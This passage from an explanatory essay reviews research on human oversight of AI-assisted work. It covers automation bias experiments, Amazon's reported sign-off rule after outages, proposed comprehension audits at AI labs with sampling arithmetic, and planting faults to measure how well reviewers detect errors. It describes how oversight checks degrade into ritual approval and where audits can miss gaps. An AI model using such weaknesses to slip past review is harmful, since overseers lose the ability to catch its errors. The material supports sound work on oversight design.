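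Adding a second person didn't help either. Both members of a pair were supposed to watch the screen, but the co-pilot also had to do 75 multiplication problems. A senior engineer who approves other people's changes between tasks is in a similar position. Skitka also cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one study, groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone.

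Later experiments tested ways to interrupt people before they accept an AI system's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some people wait for a simulated AI's advice, or decide for themselves before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and others showed people a fictional search engine's answers to medical questions, written by a language model. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were right more often. Such phrases help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

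The effect of paying for accuracy is harder to assess. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment earned money for each correct answer and still spent much less time on statements that the AI rated as certain. All of them could earn this bonus, so the experiment can't show how much they would have checked without it.

### The reported sign-off rule at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, was introducing a rule that junior and mid-level engineers must get a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon already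 had code review, but not a separate approval for AI output.

Amazon denies the reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Internal documents complicate the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reports that this was a temporary policy for about 335 systems that directly affect customers.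 Both accounts could be true if the extra steps applied to every change on those systems, AI-assisted or not. The specific rule about senior approval remains unconfirmed.

Amazon has published no figures on whether any new procedure reduced outages. Even a fall in outages would be weak evidence that a procedure worked, because companies tend to introduce rules after unusually bad weeks. Suppose a site has one severe outage a week on average, at random. A week with four or more will occur about once a year, and the next week will have one on average even if nobody changes anything. A manager who introduced a sign-off rule after the bad week would see outages fall by about three-quarters and might credit the rule.

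Unlike a limit on submissions, a sign-off rule adds work without reducing the amount to check. If a senior engineer approves changes for five colleagues who each make four a day, the 20 approvals take five hours at 15 minutes each. If the engineer has only one hour, either most of the changes wait or each one gets three minutes. The three-minute checks avoid the delay, but the approval records look the same as they would after full checks.

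The engineer who signs after three minutes also takes the blame if something breaks. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is accountable for a system they can't understand or control. The risk is greatest where staff are already overloaded. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a long-serving Amazon employee who said workloads and problems were piling up, after the company laid off more than 30,000 people in under six months.

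In June, Hembree (2026) reported in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer believes human approval breaks down under repetition. In October, Terkowitz (2026) announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the company's guideline for engineers now puts the outcome ahead of the choice of tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes this as a shift towards results for customers and away from how much AI engineers use. The change could give engineers more reason to check, but it's too recent to judge.

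### Explaining the work without AI

An oral examination can show whether the person who approved a piece of work understood it, which approval alone does not show. Bodkin and colleagues propose such examinations, which they call comprehension audits, for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They were concerned partly by the fall in human comments on open-source code.

An audit covers a meaningful piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, however many pull requests it took. It works as follows:

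1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal systems choose a piece of work, some of it at random, and study it.
2. They tell the people responsible only when it is time to schedule a meeting, which must happen too soon for anyone to catch up on work they don't understand.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
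4. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

At least one contributor must be able to answer questions on each important point. They need a thorough grasp of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. The auditors check that the contributors understood the work when they accepted it, and one critical gap is enough to fail the audit.

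After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the contributors fix the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. If a team misses the deadline for the meeting, the same restrictions apply until the meeting takes place.

Because auditors can examine only a sample, they could miss a problem entirely. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

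1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Even 22 passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%, at the 95% confidence level. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they examine.

Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Staff might cram or cheat, so the auditors give short notice and ask follow-up questions. Managers might scapegoat individuals, so the group answers collectively and nobody faces discipline. Still, colleagues in the room will know whose answer stopped the release. Auditors might be lenient with a company that pays them or gives them access, and competition might lead companies to weaken the process. The paper's strongest remedy for both problems is to require the process by law and have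 someone other than the company choose the auditors. Some might suggest that AI review AI instead, but Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this to be safe enough.

Another limitation is that people can understand work that is wrong. Under the grading rules, an error of scientific judgement is explicitly not a failure of comprehension. A researcher who can explain every step of a study could therefore pass even if its conclusion goes far beyond the evidence.

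Bodkin and colleagues report no audit results, because nobody has yet run an audit. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot would not halt any work. If it found no gaps in understanding, the researchers could not tell whether the staff understood everything or the auditors had missed the gaps. Adding a few mock audits, in which people try to explain work they have never read, would help show which was true.

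They also expect staff to check more when an audit is possible, and cite research by Mosier and her colleagues on people who felt accountable. But making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the possibility of an audit may not have one either.

### The measures ranked by evidence

The table ranks the measures from strongest to weakest evidence. Accountability comes first, despite the result for pilots, because separate groups of researchers found that it helped students. None of the experiments tested people who review code or research papers as part of their job.

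| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors in student experiments, no significant effect when imposed on pilots | Decisions made to please the audience |
| Delays, deciding first, or expressions of doubt | Less reliance on AI answers in single experiments | Slower work that people dislike |
| Training about automation errors | Fewer wrong instructions obeyed in one student experiment, but no fewer missed events | Training time |
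| A second person's approval | No benefit from a second person in the simulator, no outcome data from Amazon | Queues, ritual approval and misplaced blame |
| Comprehension audits | No trial | Expert time and halted releases |

### Planting errors to measure detection

An employer could find out whether any of these rules works by planting errors. Suppose a manager adds 20 known faults to a month's code changes and reviewers find 12. The estimated detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. (The manager must also remove the other eight before the code goes live.)

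The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If reviewers found 30 real faults that month, and real faults were as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 30/0.6 = 50 real faults, of which reviewers missed 20. Across the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 8 to 48.

If real faults are harder to find than planted ones and reviewers catch only 30% of them, the 30 real faults they found came from about 100, and they missed about 70. The test can also affect how many faults reviewers catch. Reviewers who know about it may read more carefully, and planted faults make errors more common, which could make them easier to notice.

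Larger tests are more precise. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of 1,053 testers refused a planted dangerous command, with a margin of error of only about two percentage points. Comparing two periods also takes many planted faults. For an 80% chance of confirming that a new rule had raised detection from 60% to 75%, the manager would need to plant about 150 faults before the rule and 150 after it. At 20 a month, each set would take seven and a half months.
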